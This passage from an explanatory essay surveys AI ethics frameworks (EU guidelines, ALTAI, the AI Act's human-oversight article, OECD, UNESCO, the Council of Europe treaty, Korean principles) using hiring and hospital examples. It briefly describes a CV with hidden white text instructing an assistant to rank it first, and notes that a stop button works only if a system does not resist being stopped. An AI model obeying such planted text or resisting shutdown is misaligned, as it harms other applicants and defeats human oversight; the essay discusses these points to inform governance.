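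A designer has to choose a form of human oversight and build what it needs, such as a screen that shows why an applicant ranked low and a way to overrule the ranking. The group sensibly added that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

It did not specify which arrangement suits which use, or how good the oversight has to be. If our recruiter spends ten seconds on each of the 300 applications, she finishes in 50 minutes and has been in the loop for every one, but she has probably caught nothing. She could protect applicants better under an arrangement that sounds weaker, in which she studies thirty randomly chosen applications properly and is allowed to suspend the tool.

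### Robustness, safety and explainability

Under technical robustness and safety, the group asked that systems reliably behave as intended while minimising unintended harm. This is close to intent alignment, though the group did not specify whose intention counts. It also asked designers to protect systems against attack, give them a fallback plan, make them accurate, and ensure that others can reproduce their results. If errors are unavoidable, the system should indicate how likely they are.

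An applicant might hide a line of white text in a CV telling the assistant to rank it first. A robust assistant would ignore the line. If a CV is in a language the assistant hasn't been tested on, it could fall back to passing the CV to the recruiter without a score. These are ordinary engineering tasks, and a tester can check them by sending in doctored CVs. The group tied the necessary precautions to the size of the risk, but it didn't specify what error rate would be too high for hiring or for medicine.

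Explainability covers both a system's technical process and the human decisions around it. Anyone whose life a system significantly affects should be able to demand a suitable and timely explanation that they can understand. A designer must therefore keep records of the data and the method, and be able to explain a decision to a rejected applicant as well as to a regulator.

The requirement depends mostly on what counts as a "suitable" explanation. "You scored 61 and the cut-off was 64" is true but gives an applicant nothing useful. "With two more years of database work you would have made the list" is something the applicant can use or dispute, but it omits everything else that affected the score. A large language model can also write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it arrived at the ranking. The group acknowledged that making a system easier to explain may make it less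 accurate, but did not say how much accuracy to give up. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta remark that it was unclear how anyone should meet the requirement while researchers were still looking for a solution. Sabine Köszegi, a professor of labour science who worked on the guidelines, told them much the same.

### Non-discrimination, and three possible shortlists

On non-discrimination, the group told designers to look for historical bias and gaps in their data, remove discriminatory bias during collection where possible, and consult the people a system affects. A company that follows these steps may still not know which shortlist is fair.

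Suppose again that 200 men and 100 women apply over a quarter. Of these, 80 of the men (40%) and 20 of the women (20%) would do the job well, perhaps because the local training courses have admitted few women. The assistant can identify suitable applicants perfectly, so nothing that follows is due to error. The company will interview 60 men and has to decide how the assistant should treat the women.

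| | Equal shares | Equal chances | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men put forward | 60, all suitable | 60, all suitable | 60, all suitable |
| Women put forward | 30, of whom 20 suitable | 15, all suitable | 30, of whom 15 suitable |
| Share of all men and of all women put forward | 30% and 30% | 30% and 15% | 30% and 30% |
| Chance for a suitable man and a suitable woman | 75% and 100% | 75% and 75% | 75% and 75% |

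With equal shares, each sex gets the same proportion of interviews, but a suitable man has a smaller chance than a suitable woman, and ten unsuitable women get interviews while twenty suitable men do not. With equal chances, sex makes no difference to a suitable applicant, but the women's rate is half the men's, far below the four-fifths threshold. The last column satisfies both measures, but the result is absurd because the assistant turns away five women who could do the job and puts forward fifteen who could not.

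More data would not remove the conflict. Let *p* be the proportion of a group that is suitable, *t* the chance that a suitable member goes forward and *f* the chance that an unsuitable member does. The share of the group that goes forward is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for men and women but *p* differs, the two shares are equal only when *t* equals *f*, which means the tool is no better than random selection. So any useful tool that treats equally suitable people alike will put forward unequal shares of groups that differ in suitability.

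The group's principle of fairness supports equal shares, because it includes a just distribution of benefits and costs, and also equal chances, because it includes freedom from unfair bias. The right choice may depend on whether past managers rated women fairly, which cannot be learned from the company's data. In practice, "suitable" usually means that those managers gave similar people good ratings. If they underrated women, and 40 of the 100 women were really suitable, the "equal chances" assistant puts forward only 15 of those 40. A suitable woman's chance is then 37.5%, half that of a suitable man, even though the chances look equal in the company's records.

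The law behind the principle is more useful here than the principle itself. EU law prohibits a neutral-looking practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify it by a legitimate aim and show that the means are appropriate and necessary. The law doesn't set a number either, but under it a company with a 15% rate for women should be able to defend its measure of suitability.

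### Required and forbidden behaviour, and the ALTAI questions

The expert group also advised on how to build its requirements into a system's architecture. Engineers could write a "white list" of behaviours or states that the system must always keep to and a "black list" of those it must avoid, and have a separate process monitor whether it complies. For systems that learn, the group applied the requirements to each step of the cycle of sensing, planning and acting. The system should detect everything in its surroundings that bears on the requirements, consider only plans that respect them, and take only actions that carry them out. The IEEE committee's gateway of 2019, which checks a learning system's proposals against explicit rules, is much the same idea.

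The white list might require the hiring assistant to record its reasons for every ranking, and the black list might forbid it to read a date of birth or send a rejection by itself. Such rules are easy to enforce and audit. But they work for single acts, and discrimination is often a pattern across hundreds of decisions that each look harmless. To detect that pattern, the monitoring process would have to count results over a quarter, and someone would first have to choose a column in the table above.

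The group attached a trial list of questions to the 2019 guidelines and revised it after a pilot with more than 350 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). The final version, *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), appeared in July 2020. The first questions cover a company's effects on fundamental rights. One, quoted in the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020), is whether the company has processes to test for and correct infringements of free expression. Questions on each of the seven requirements follow. Those on oversight cover which of the three arrangements the company uses, whether it has trained the overseers, and whether there is a stop button or a safe way to abort an operation.

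ALTAI's fairness questions cover whether the company's definition of fairness is in common use, whether it considered others, whether it consulted the people affected and whether it measures the result. These questions are useful because they would make a careless company notice that it had a choice to make. But two companies could answer yes to all of them even if one defined fairness as equal shares and the other as equal chances. The company also does the assessment itself, and the expert group stated in a disclaimer that it does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements.

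### The dispute over red lines

The group had planned stricter guidelines. According to Klöver and Fanta, it asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", or limits on the use of AI that would be non-negotiable in Europe. They held workshops and proposed several, covering autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic facial identification and systems that pass themselves off as human, among other uses. Industry members then pressed the group to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, said the main force behind this was Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

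Much of this had happened by December 2018. The draft published that month has a section on "critical concerns" where the red lines might have stood, and in it the members acknowledge that they could not agree how serious the concerns were. In March 2019, weeks before the final guidelines were published, Metzinger (2019) reported in *AI at the Service of Society*, a set of slides for the European Parliament, that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more". The final version kept the same topics but moved them towards the back, as examples.

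Metzinger called this "ethics washing". Times Higher Education reported that he told university leaders that companies organise and cultivate ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation. The group's membership gives the charge some support. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 representatives of companies and their associations, half the group, and four experts in ethics. They also report that the group interrupted its discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines.

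Some of the evidence does not fit the charge of "washing", though. In the same op-ed, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best document on the subject in the world. The guidelines exclude dignity from any balancing exercise, and they say that a system should not go ahead in its current form where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. This is a kind of red line, although the company decides for itself whether it has reached one. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group's work, described the guidelines as part of "a continuous journey towards an appropriate governance framework" in the subtitle of *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). Two months after the Commission's preliminary White Paper of February 2020, Metzinger and a fellow member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, were still complaining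 in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The Commission did propose a law in 2021, so "washing" seems to describe what some members wanted from the guidelines but not what the guidelines led to.

### Long-term risks, and a footnote on alignment

Under the heading "Potential longer-term concerns", the draft also named artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. It described this concern as highly controversial within the group. It argued that the probability might be very low but the harm could be very high, so it made sense to keep such risks in view and put some resources into understanding them. A footnote added that self-improving AI "might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them", because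 nothing would guarantee that its goals stayed the same from one generation of the system to the next.

This footnote comes closer to the technical problem of value alignment than anything in the seven requirements. Human oversight and black lists both rest on the assumption that the system stays roughly as its designers made it. The IEEE's committee on general AI had worried about this assumption in 2016.

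In the final version, a short paragraph and a footnote replaced the passage. The paragraph recommends regularly reassessing long-term concerns, and the footnote says that many people consider things such as superintelligence unrealistic. Neither includes the remark on losing alignment. Klöver and Fanta report that the members who threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in were the ethicist Virginia Dignum and Floridi, both academics, so industry pressure does not explain this change very well. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the mathematician Häggström shares Metzinger's disappointment. He had worked with Metzinger on passages for the guidelines that the group did not adopt.

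Some ethicists thought that talk of superintelligence distracted from existing harms, such as biased hiring. That worry is reasonable because a forty-page document has limited space, but it is a better reason to keep a passage on superintelligence short than to refuse to sign one.

### What the AI Act kept

The AI Act's purposes still include promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Recital 27 refers to the expert group's work and lists all seven requirements. A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains a law's aims and can guide courts in interpreting it, but creates no duties by itself. Recital 27 describes the seven as non-binding principles, although the group had called them requirements and meant them to make its principles concrete. It encourages companies and standards bodies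 to take them into account in voluntary codes and standards.

Several of them also reappear as binding rules for "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, education and credit. These rules cover data quality and bias, accuracy and robustness, and explaining decisions to the people affected. Some of Metzinger's red lines returned too, with exceptions. The Act bans certain kinds of social scoring and most live facial recognition by police in public places, and requires that people be able to tell when they are dealing with a machine. It does not apply to military systems.

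Article 14 turns human oversight into a duty. The full text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, says that providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so the target is again largely a body of law. The measures must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider either builds them in or specifies them for the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

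- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it misbehaves;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The AI Act drops the phrases "in the loop" and "in command" but keeps recognisable versions of the arrangements. The right not to use the system corresponds to human-in-command, and the stop button to human-on-the-loop. The Act requires a human in the loop for one use, the remote identification of people by their faces or other bodily features, where the deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Where this rule would be disproportionate, EU or national law can lift it for police, migration,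 border and asylum authorities, whose mistakes could do people the most harm.

It is hard to establish whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on how well overseers perform. With a checklist, an inspector would confirm that the hiring assistant has an override button and that the recruiter has attended a course. In an experiment, the inspector might give recruiters 100 shortlists, plant a serious error in 20 of them and count how many the recruiters correct. If they corrected only three, their oversight would be ineffective in practice. Article 14 does not specify which test to use or how many corrections would be enough. For automation bias, it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it, which may not help much if Robinette's emergency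 experiment is any guide.

A stop button is also reliable only if the system does not try to avoid being stopped, but Article 14 contains no equivalent of corrigibility. Lawmakers instead raised their concern about control and alignment with human intent in recital 110, which covers general-purpose AI models.

Most of this is not yet in force. The ban on social scoring and the other original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, but in July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 14. For stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's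 *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025, updated October 2026), which lists the late arrival of harmonised standards as one reason for the delay. Until December 2027, a company can sell a hiring assistant that nobody can effectively oversee and not be in breach of Article 14, although an employer that uses it is already subject to the discrimination law that the expert group started from.

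## Principles agreed between governments, 2019 to 2026

In May 2019, six weeks after the EU's expert group presented its guidelines, the 36 members of the OECD and six other countries, including Brazil and Argentina, signed up to a set of AI principles (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). In June the leaders of the G20, which also includes China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's. Welcoming a text is a weaker commitment than signing up to it, but the wording was evidently acceptable to China as well as to the OECD's members.

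The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles. Since a revision in 2024 they read roughly as follows:

1. **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequalities and protecting the environment.
2. **Rule of law, human rights and democratic values.** Those who build and use AI should respect these, along with fairness and privacy, throughout a system's life and provide for human oversight.
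3. **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with AI, and those whom it harms should get information they can use to challenge the output.
4. **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in adverse conditions.
5. **Accountability.** Those responsible should keep records that let others trace a decision, and should manage risks at every stage.

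The OECD addresses most of this to "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active part in an AI system's lifecycle. In the hiring example, that includes both the firm that sells the assistant and the employer that uses it. They must align their conduct with law, human rights and democratic values, much as in the EU guidelines. The OECD gives no test of whether they have done so, and three of the five principles limit a duty to what the state of the art allows. That limit is fair to engineers, but it also means that a maker has less to explain when it is poorly understood why its model ranks one CV above another.

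The OECD's expert group first met in September 2018, and ministers adopted its recommendation only eight months later. Agreement came quickly partly because a recommendation has no legal force, and partly because half of its ten headings are policies many governments would favour anyway, such as investing in research and retraining workers. The preamble also refers to turning trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". Governments could agree that customers avoid machines they distrust, even if they disagreed about what makes a life good.

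### Objectives that nobody defined

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". In November 2023 it replaced this phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives". The change matters for value alignment because an implicit objective may be one that nobody chose. If the hiring assistant learns from past decisions to favour men with unbroken careers, it has a goal that its maker never specified. According to the *OECD AI Principles overview*, the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use the OECD's definition in their laws or guidance.

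The May 2024 revision added a clause saying that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system if it risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". The clause therefore calls for more than a way to stop the system. It can also apply before any harm is done, so an employer could invoke it as soon as a hiring assistant starts to rank applicants in a way the employer did not intend.

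But the OECD does not specify who has to find the behaviour undesired. The employer may be content with a ranking that a rejected applicant finds outrageous. The clause also requires mechanisms only "as appropriate", and it covers what people can do to a system without addressing whether the system is inclined to resist. The IEEE's committee on general AI had asked for systems with no incentive to resist correction, but a company can meet the OECD's clause with a system that has such an incentive, as long as the override still works.

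*The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) lists the other changes. Governments added passages on misinformation and misuse, replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight", and moved risk management and traceability from the safety principle to the accountability principle. Giardini and Fritz had been sorting 74 types of requirement in national AI rules under the five principles. When they adapted their scheme to the new text, accountability's share rose to 32%, mainly because of the move, although no country had changed its rules. If an analyst reports that a country's law stresses accountability more than safety, the difference may therefore come from how the OECD groups requirements under its principles.

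### Six steps for companies

On 19 February 2026 the OECD published guidance on how companies can put the principles into practice, according to Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Due diligence here means looking for the harm a business does or might do, and dealing with it. The OECD took the six steps from its existing guidelines for multinational companies. For the maker of the hiring assistant they might look like this:

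| Step | What the maker might do |
|---|---|
| Embed responsible conduct in policies and management | Give a named manager the power to block a release |
| Identify and assess actual and possible harm | Submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex; ask unions and rejected applicants about problems |
| Stop, prevent or reduce the harm | Remove the bonus for unbroken employment |
| Track the results | Count the men and women put forward each quarter |
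| Communicate | Publish the counts and warn the employers who use the tool |
| Provide remedies or help others to do so | Trace the women whom the tool wrongly marked down and get their applications reconsidered |

The last step is the most distinctive, because most guidelines are about preventing harm. The OECD says other frameworks cover remedies and the involvement of affected people less fully. The steps also avoid Großmann's problem of inferring misalignment from bad results, because a company has to deal with the harm whether the assistant had the wrong goal or pursued the right one clumsily.

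The result then depends on whether the company looks for the right risks. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch writes that civil society groups and unions lobbied for two years for a strong text, and complains that the final version "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI". It still considers the guidance useful. The complaint has some merit, because a company that has thought only about sex discrimination will not test for disability discrimination, and the OECD says its practical examples are not an exhaustive checklist.

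The guidance is voluntary, but outsiders can put modest pressure on companies by complaining to a National Contact Point. Governments that adhere to the guidelines for multinationals run these offices, which take complaints about companies and offer mediation. They cannot issue fines, but a company may want to avoid having to explain itself to one. Australia's contact point, AusNCP, told companies about the new guidance in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) and described it as the most comprehensive of its kind.

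### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO sought agreement among a much larger and more varied group of countries. Its General Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021. All 193 member states backed it, according to UN News in *193 countries adopt the first global agreement* (2021). They included China, Russia, Iran and Cuba.

The Recommendation starts from four values: human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Six of its ten principles are familiar: safety, fairness, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability. The other four are proportionality, sustainability, public understanding of AI, and governance that adapts and involves many groups. The Recommendation then sets out actions for governments in eleven policy areas, including education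 and health.

A UNESCO flyer describes the Recommendation as protecting human rights "anchored in binding international laws" while anticipating "moral obligations yet to be codified". The alignment target therefore combines existing treaty law with predictions about future obligations. UN News reported that the Recommendation "explicitly bans" social scoring and mass surveillance. However, a recommendation cannot legally ban anything, so a government that believes its cameras serve public safety can vote for the ban and keep using them.

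UNESCO's text gives diversity more attention than the OECD's does. For example, UNESCO recommends that governments use AI to preserve endangered and indigenous languages, and study how automatic translation and voice assistants affect the nuances of human speech. But it places respect for diversity within the limits of international human rights law, the same order of priority that the IEEE's norm committee had reached in 2019.

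That order can be hard to apply. Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to answer patients' questions in a country where families customarily decide whether a dying relative should hear the diagnosis. An old man asks the assistant what his scan showed, but his son has told the staff not to tell him. Respect for the country's customs favours the son, while the man's dignity and autonomy favour an honest answer. The limit on diversity suggests that the assistant should answer the father honestly, but the son could reply that the family is protecting his father's dignity by withholding the diagnosis.

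### Decisions over life and death

According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, states should make sure they can always trace legal and ethical liability for an AI system to people, and "as a rule" life-and-death decisions "should not be ceded to AI systems". Some such qualification is necessary. For example, an implanted defibrillator decides within seconds whether to shock a failing heart, and the patient would die if it had to wait for a doctor's permission.

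It can be hard to tell when someone has ceded a decision. If a hospital has one free intensive care bed and a doctor only glances at software's ranking of the patients before confirming it, the doctor has formally decided, but in practice the software's ranking determines who gets the bed. The hospital could check for this by planting errors in the ranking, as in the test of the recruiter's oversight. The liability rule can also backfire, because a hospital may keep a doctor in the process mainly to have someone to blame.

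### Two assessment tools and an American departure

UNESCO launched two tools in December 2022 to help put the Recommendation into practice. Governments use the Readiness Assessment Methodology to examine their own laws, institutions and skills. The Ethical Impact Assessment is for judging the effects of particular AI systems. A UNESCO document describes both as ways to assess, among other things, the "alignment of AI systems" with the Recommendation.

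UNESCO's AI readiness assessment applies alignment to the state rather than to individual AI systems. Chile's report recommends laws on data protection and cybersecurity, AI strategies for municipalities, retraining for workers and a specialised body to oversee AI policy, according to Indice Latam. India released its report at a summit in New Delhi (CADE, *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment*, 2026), and Kazakhstan began its own assessment in May 2026 (AI Spectrum India, *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology*, 2026). These efforts may be worthwhile, and countries without a data protection law probably gain the most. But a country could follow every recommendation while its hospitals use a triage tool that nobody has ever tested.

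The United States did not vote on the Recommendation in 2021 because it had left UNESCO. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again. A White House spokesperson said that UNESCO "supports woke, divisive cultural and social causes", as Africanews reported in *US leaves UNESCO again* (2025). The withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, and the United States remains a full member until then, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). The withdrawal changes little legally, since the Recommendation created hardly any duties. But many of the most widely used AI models come from American companies, and the government best placed to influence those companies will no longer take part.

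### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024 and describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind (Council of Europe, 2026). Its seven principles are familiar from earlier agreements. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024) lists them as human dignity and individual autonomy; transparency and oversight; accountability for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law; equality; privacy; reliability; and safe innovation.

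The difference is that the convention legally binds the states that ratify it. Suppose a city council and a private bank both use the hiring assistant. A state that has ratified the convention must apply its principles to the council, and also to any company that acts on the council's behalf. For the bank, the state only has to "address risks and impacts", and may choose how. The convention does not cover national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the treaty's treatment of public and private users to the setting in which governments negotiated it.

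Governments have so far declared different choices. Norway will apply the principles to private companies too. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on the AI Act, so its compliance for hiring tools depends largely on the high-risk rules it has postponed.

The convention does not bind anyone yet. It takes effect about three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, and only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, at least three member states must still ratify the convention, and it cannot take effect before February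 2027.

### South Korea's national list

Individual governments have written lists of their own, and South Korea's is among the most recent. Its science ministry published AI ethics standards in December 2020, with three basic principles and ten requirements. On 24 August 2026 it announced a replacement, which Lee (2026) describes in *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics*. It has three core values:

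- **Human dignity.** AI should treat people as ends in themselves.
- **The common good.** AI should promote social trust and collective interests as well as individual benefit.
- **The sustainability of humanity.** AI should benefit future generations as well as the present one.

Seven principles come under these: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability, and transparency. Human-centredness means AI should support people's judgement rather than replace it, so developers should define AI's role clearly, let people intervene when necessary, and guard against over-reliance.

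Accountability was among the ten requirements of 2020 but was not a separate principle in the ministry's draft of May 2026. The ministry put it back after receiving 116 written opinions, as 최 (2026) reported in *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질* for the news site iNews24. The consultation thus restored an old demand but did not produce a new one. At a public debate that August, the ministry's head of AI policy, Kim Kyung-man, said that participation and debate mattered even more than the content, and that the standards should change with the times. This is close to Gabriel's view that the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles. However, 116 opinions is rather limited participation for a country of more than 50 million people.

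Critics said Korea's AI ethics principles lacked force and detail. Lee, in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026), quotes Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI policy at Gachon University: "there are no sanctions for not following them." Choi thought companies and industries should write codes for particular services, rather than the government turning the principles into detailed rules, because ethical problems differ so much between industries. An industry official dismissed the principles as "things that we obviously need to do anyway".

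The lack of sanctions is a less serious weakness than the lack of detail, because South Korea also has a binding AI law. The official's remark illustrates the lack of detail. If the hiring assistant rejects 280 of the 300 applicants and the recruiter chooses among the remaining twenty, its maker can say that it supports her judgement because she makes the final choice, while the rejected applicants can say that it replaced her judgement because nobody read their applications. A company that can answer yes to every principle whatever its product does will naturally feel that it already complies. The ministry plans case-based guidance and sector checklists, and a ruling on a case like this one would be more useful than adding an eighth principle.

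### Human rights as a target

The international texts all rely on human rights, and the EU's expert group did too. Korea's list begins with dignity, the idea on which most declarations of rights rest. If AI should align with something that people all over the world already accept, human rights look like the obvious choice. Gabriel gives the most careful argument for this, using the idea of an "overlapping consensus" from the political philosopher John Rawls. It runs roughly as follows:

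1. People hold different religious and moral views, and free discussion will not bring them all to the same one.
2. It would be wrong to build AI on one group's view and impose it on everybody else.
3. People can accept the same principle for different reasons. A Christian may reject torture because God made human beings in his image, and a utilitarian because it causes terrible suffering.
4. Thinkers from Western, African, Islamic and Confucian traditions have found reasons of their own to support a core of human rights, such as protection from violence and access to food, shelter and education.
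5. An AI system that respected this core would therefore not impose a foreign morality on anyone who shares one of these views.

Gabriel treats this as one of several possible methods. Others include asking which principles people would choose if they did not know their own position in society, and combining people's actual views through voting or a similar process. The argument from overlapping consensus has a good historical precedent. When UNESCO asked philosophers in 1947 what human rights rest on, one of them, Jacques Maritain, reported that people from opposed camps could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

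A sceptic will answer that governments wrote these texts, and that governments settle for wording they can accept. On this view, a declaration is like a truce between parties that still disagree. Rawls distinguished a truce, which each side keeps only while it suits them, from an overlapping consensus, in which each side supports the principles on its own moral grounds and would still support them if it became more powerful.

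A fair amount of evidence supports the sceptical view that governments have agreed on wording without resolving their disagreements about values. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights passed in 1948 without a vote against it, but eight countries abstained, including Saudi Arabia, which objected to the freedom to change one's religion. The AI texts contain phrases such as "as appropriate", which let a government sign without changing anything. A country where families decide whether a patient hears the diagnosis and a country where doctors must tell the patient could both vote for UNESCO's Recommendation, and each could cite it in defence of its own practice.

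One reply to the sceptic is that Gabriel's consensus is among people, not governments, and that a government jailing its critics is poor evidence of what its people believe about free speech. This reply rescues the argument, but it also means that the signatures of 193 governments do very little to support it, and somebody would have to ask the people themselves.

Another reply, from Rawls, is that a truce can grow into a consensus. Catholics and Protestants in Europe first tolerated each other out of exhaustion, and their descendants came to believe in toleration. Something similar may happen with AI principles, but it would take generations, and developers have to decide now what their systems will do.

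Human rights are also set out in treaties, some of them fairly exact, and interpreted by courts. Under the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, for instance, people have the right to know what information doctors have collected about their health, and the right not to be told. In a country that has ratified it, the old man who asks about his scan should normally get an answer, whatever his son prefers. Here human rights law settles a disagreement about values in favour of one side. A family that thinks the custom is right will not see the result as something everyone already accepted.

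In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) deny that agreement makes a target right. They propose a fixed floor for every AI system, which should be as competent as possible at solving the user's problem within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above that floor, the system may adapt to local values. They fear that if people with bad values help negotiate the standards, the result "risks endorsing those values through the procedure itself". They also want tests that do not depend on anyone's approval, such as forecasting scores for accuracy.

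Those tests are an advantage over anything in the governments' texts. But someone has to choose the floor, and a government that rejects human rights as Western may well reject this floor too. Lawfulness is also a weak substitute for rights. If a law required hospitals to report gay patients to the police, the right to privacy would give a hospital's AI assistant a reason to refuse, but lawfulness would not. Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem, yet patients most need protection when the law is unjust.

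Their proposal distinguishes the goal a system pursues from the limits on how it may pursue it, a distinction that also helps with human rights. Rights work better as limits than as goals. They rule out torture, discrimination and secret surveillance, which people with very different views can agree to prohibit, but an assistant that refused every request would violate hardly anyone's rights and still be useless. Rights also mostly set out what states owe to people, so freedom of expression stops a government from silencing a columnist but does not determine whether a chatbot should help write the column.

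In the hospital, then, human rights law can require the assistant to answer the old man's question truthfully, but it gives little guidance on whether to ask first how much he wants to know, whether to suggest waiting until a doctor can sit down with him, or what to say to the son afterwards.

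## Whether the guidelines agree and whether they change anything, studies since 2018

Governments and companies can endorse the same word, such as "dignity" or "fairness", without settling what they mean by it. To find out how much the writers of AI ethics guidelines agree, several research teams have collected the documents and counted what is in them. Far fewer have tested whether guidelines change anyone's decisions.

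Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) produced probably the best-known count of principles in AI ethics guidelines. They gathered 84 documents from link collections, Google searches and the references in documents they had already found, searching until 23 April 2019. One researcher read all the documents and tagged each relevant passage, producing 3,457 tags. Two researchers then sorted the 1,180 tags about ethical principles into eleven principles. Passages about explainability or disclosure, for example, counted towards transparency.

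Fjeld and colleagues (2020) found eight common themes in 36 documents, according to *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023). In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Hagendorff chose 21 guidelines that had proved relevant in international debate. He counted an issue as present only if a guideline gave it at least a paragraph, except in documents so short that they consist of brief mentions.

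| Demand | Jobin's 84 documents | Fjeld's 36 documents | Hagendorff's 21 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% | 71% |
| Fairness | 81% | 100% | 81% |
| Safety | 71%, together with other kinds of harm | 81% | 71% |
| Human control | No category of its own | 69% | 57% |
| Human values | No category of its own | 69% | No category of its own |

Hagendorff's published version covers 22 guidelines, and the figures hardly change. The summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* gives a figure of 54% for human oversight.

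Transparency and fairness rank near the top in every study. The ranking of human control varies more, because it depends on the list of principles the researchers used. Jobin and colleagues had no heading for it, so they presumably counted a demand that people be able to overrule a hiring assistant under autonomy (34 of 84 documents), responsibility or safety. Clarke instead scored 22 documents against a list of 50 principles, which makes the documents easier to compare but cannot reveal a principle missing from the list.

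Hagendorff noticed that the most frequent demands are those for which engineers already have technical fixes or are working on them. Privacy and fairness, unlike solidarity, have mathematical definitions. This may partly explain why some demands are more common, but many countries also had laws on privacy and discrimination long before anyone wrote AI guidelines, and a committee short of time will start from existing law.

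### Where value alignment went

Value alignment barely appears in these counts. Jobin and colleagues mention "aligning AI with human values" once, as one of several strategies for doing good. They attribute it to two documents, Dubai's AI principles and version 2 of the IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design, yet their sample also included the Asilomar principles, the tenth of which is titled "Value Alignment".

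Corrêa and colleagues did include alignment among the 17 principles they found in 200 documents, under the category "human-centeredness/alignment". But they describe this category as a "catch-all" that writers often define as a collection of things humans value, such as freedom, privacy and non-discrimination. By that definition, a document that endorses all the other principles also endorses alignment. A high count for the category would therefore be weak evidence that anyone had thought about a system's goals. The same caution applies to the finding that 69% of Fjeld's documents promote "human values".

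A mistake by Hagendorff supports the same conclusion. Hagendorff reports that none of the 21 guidelines discusses the danger of a malevolent artificial general intelligence or existential threats, and suggests that they omit the subject because computer scientists write most of them and "real" experts consider strong AI rather absurd. But the guidelines include version 1 of Ethically Aligned Design, which has a chapter on general and superintelligent AI, and the OpenAI Charter, which is entirely about artificial general intelligence.

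### What counting words cannot show

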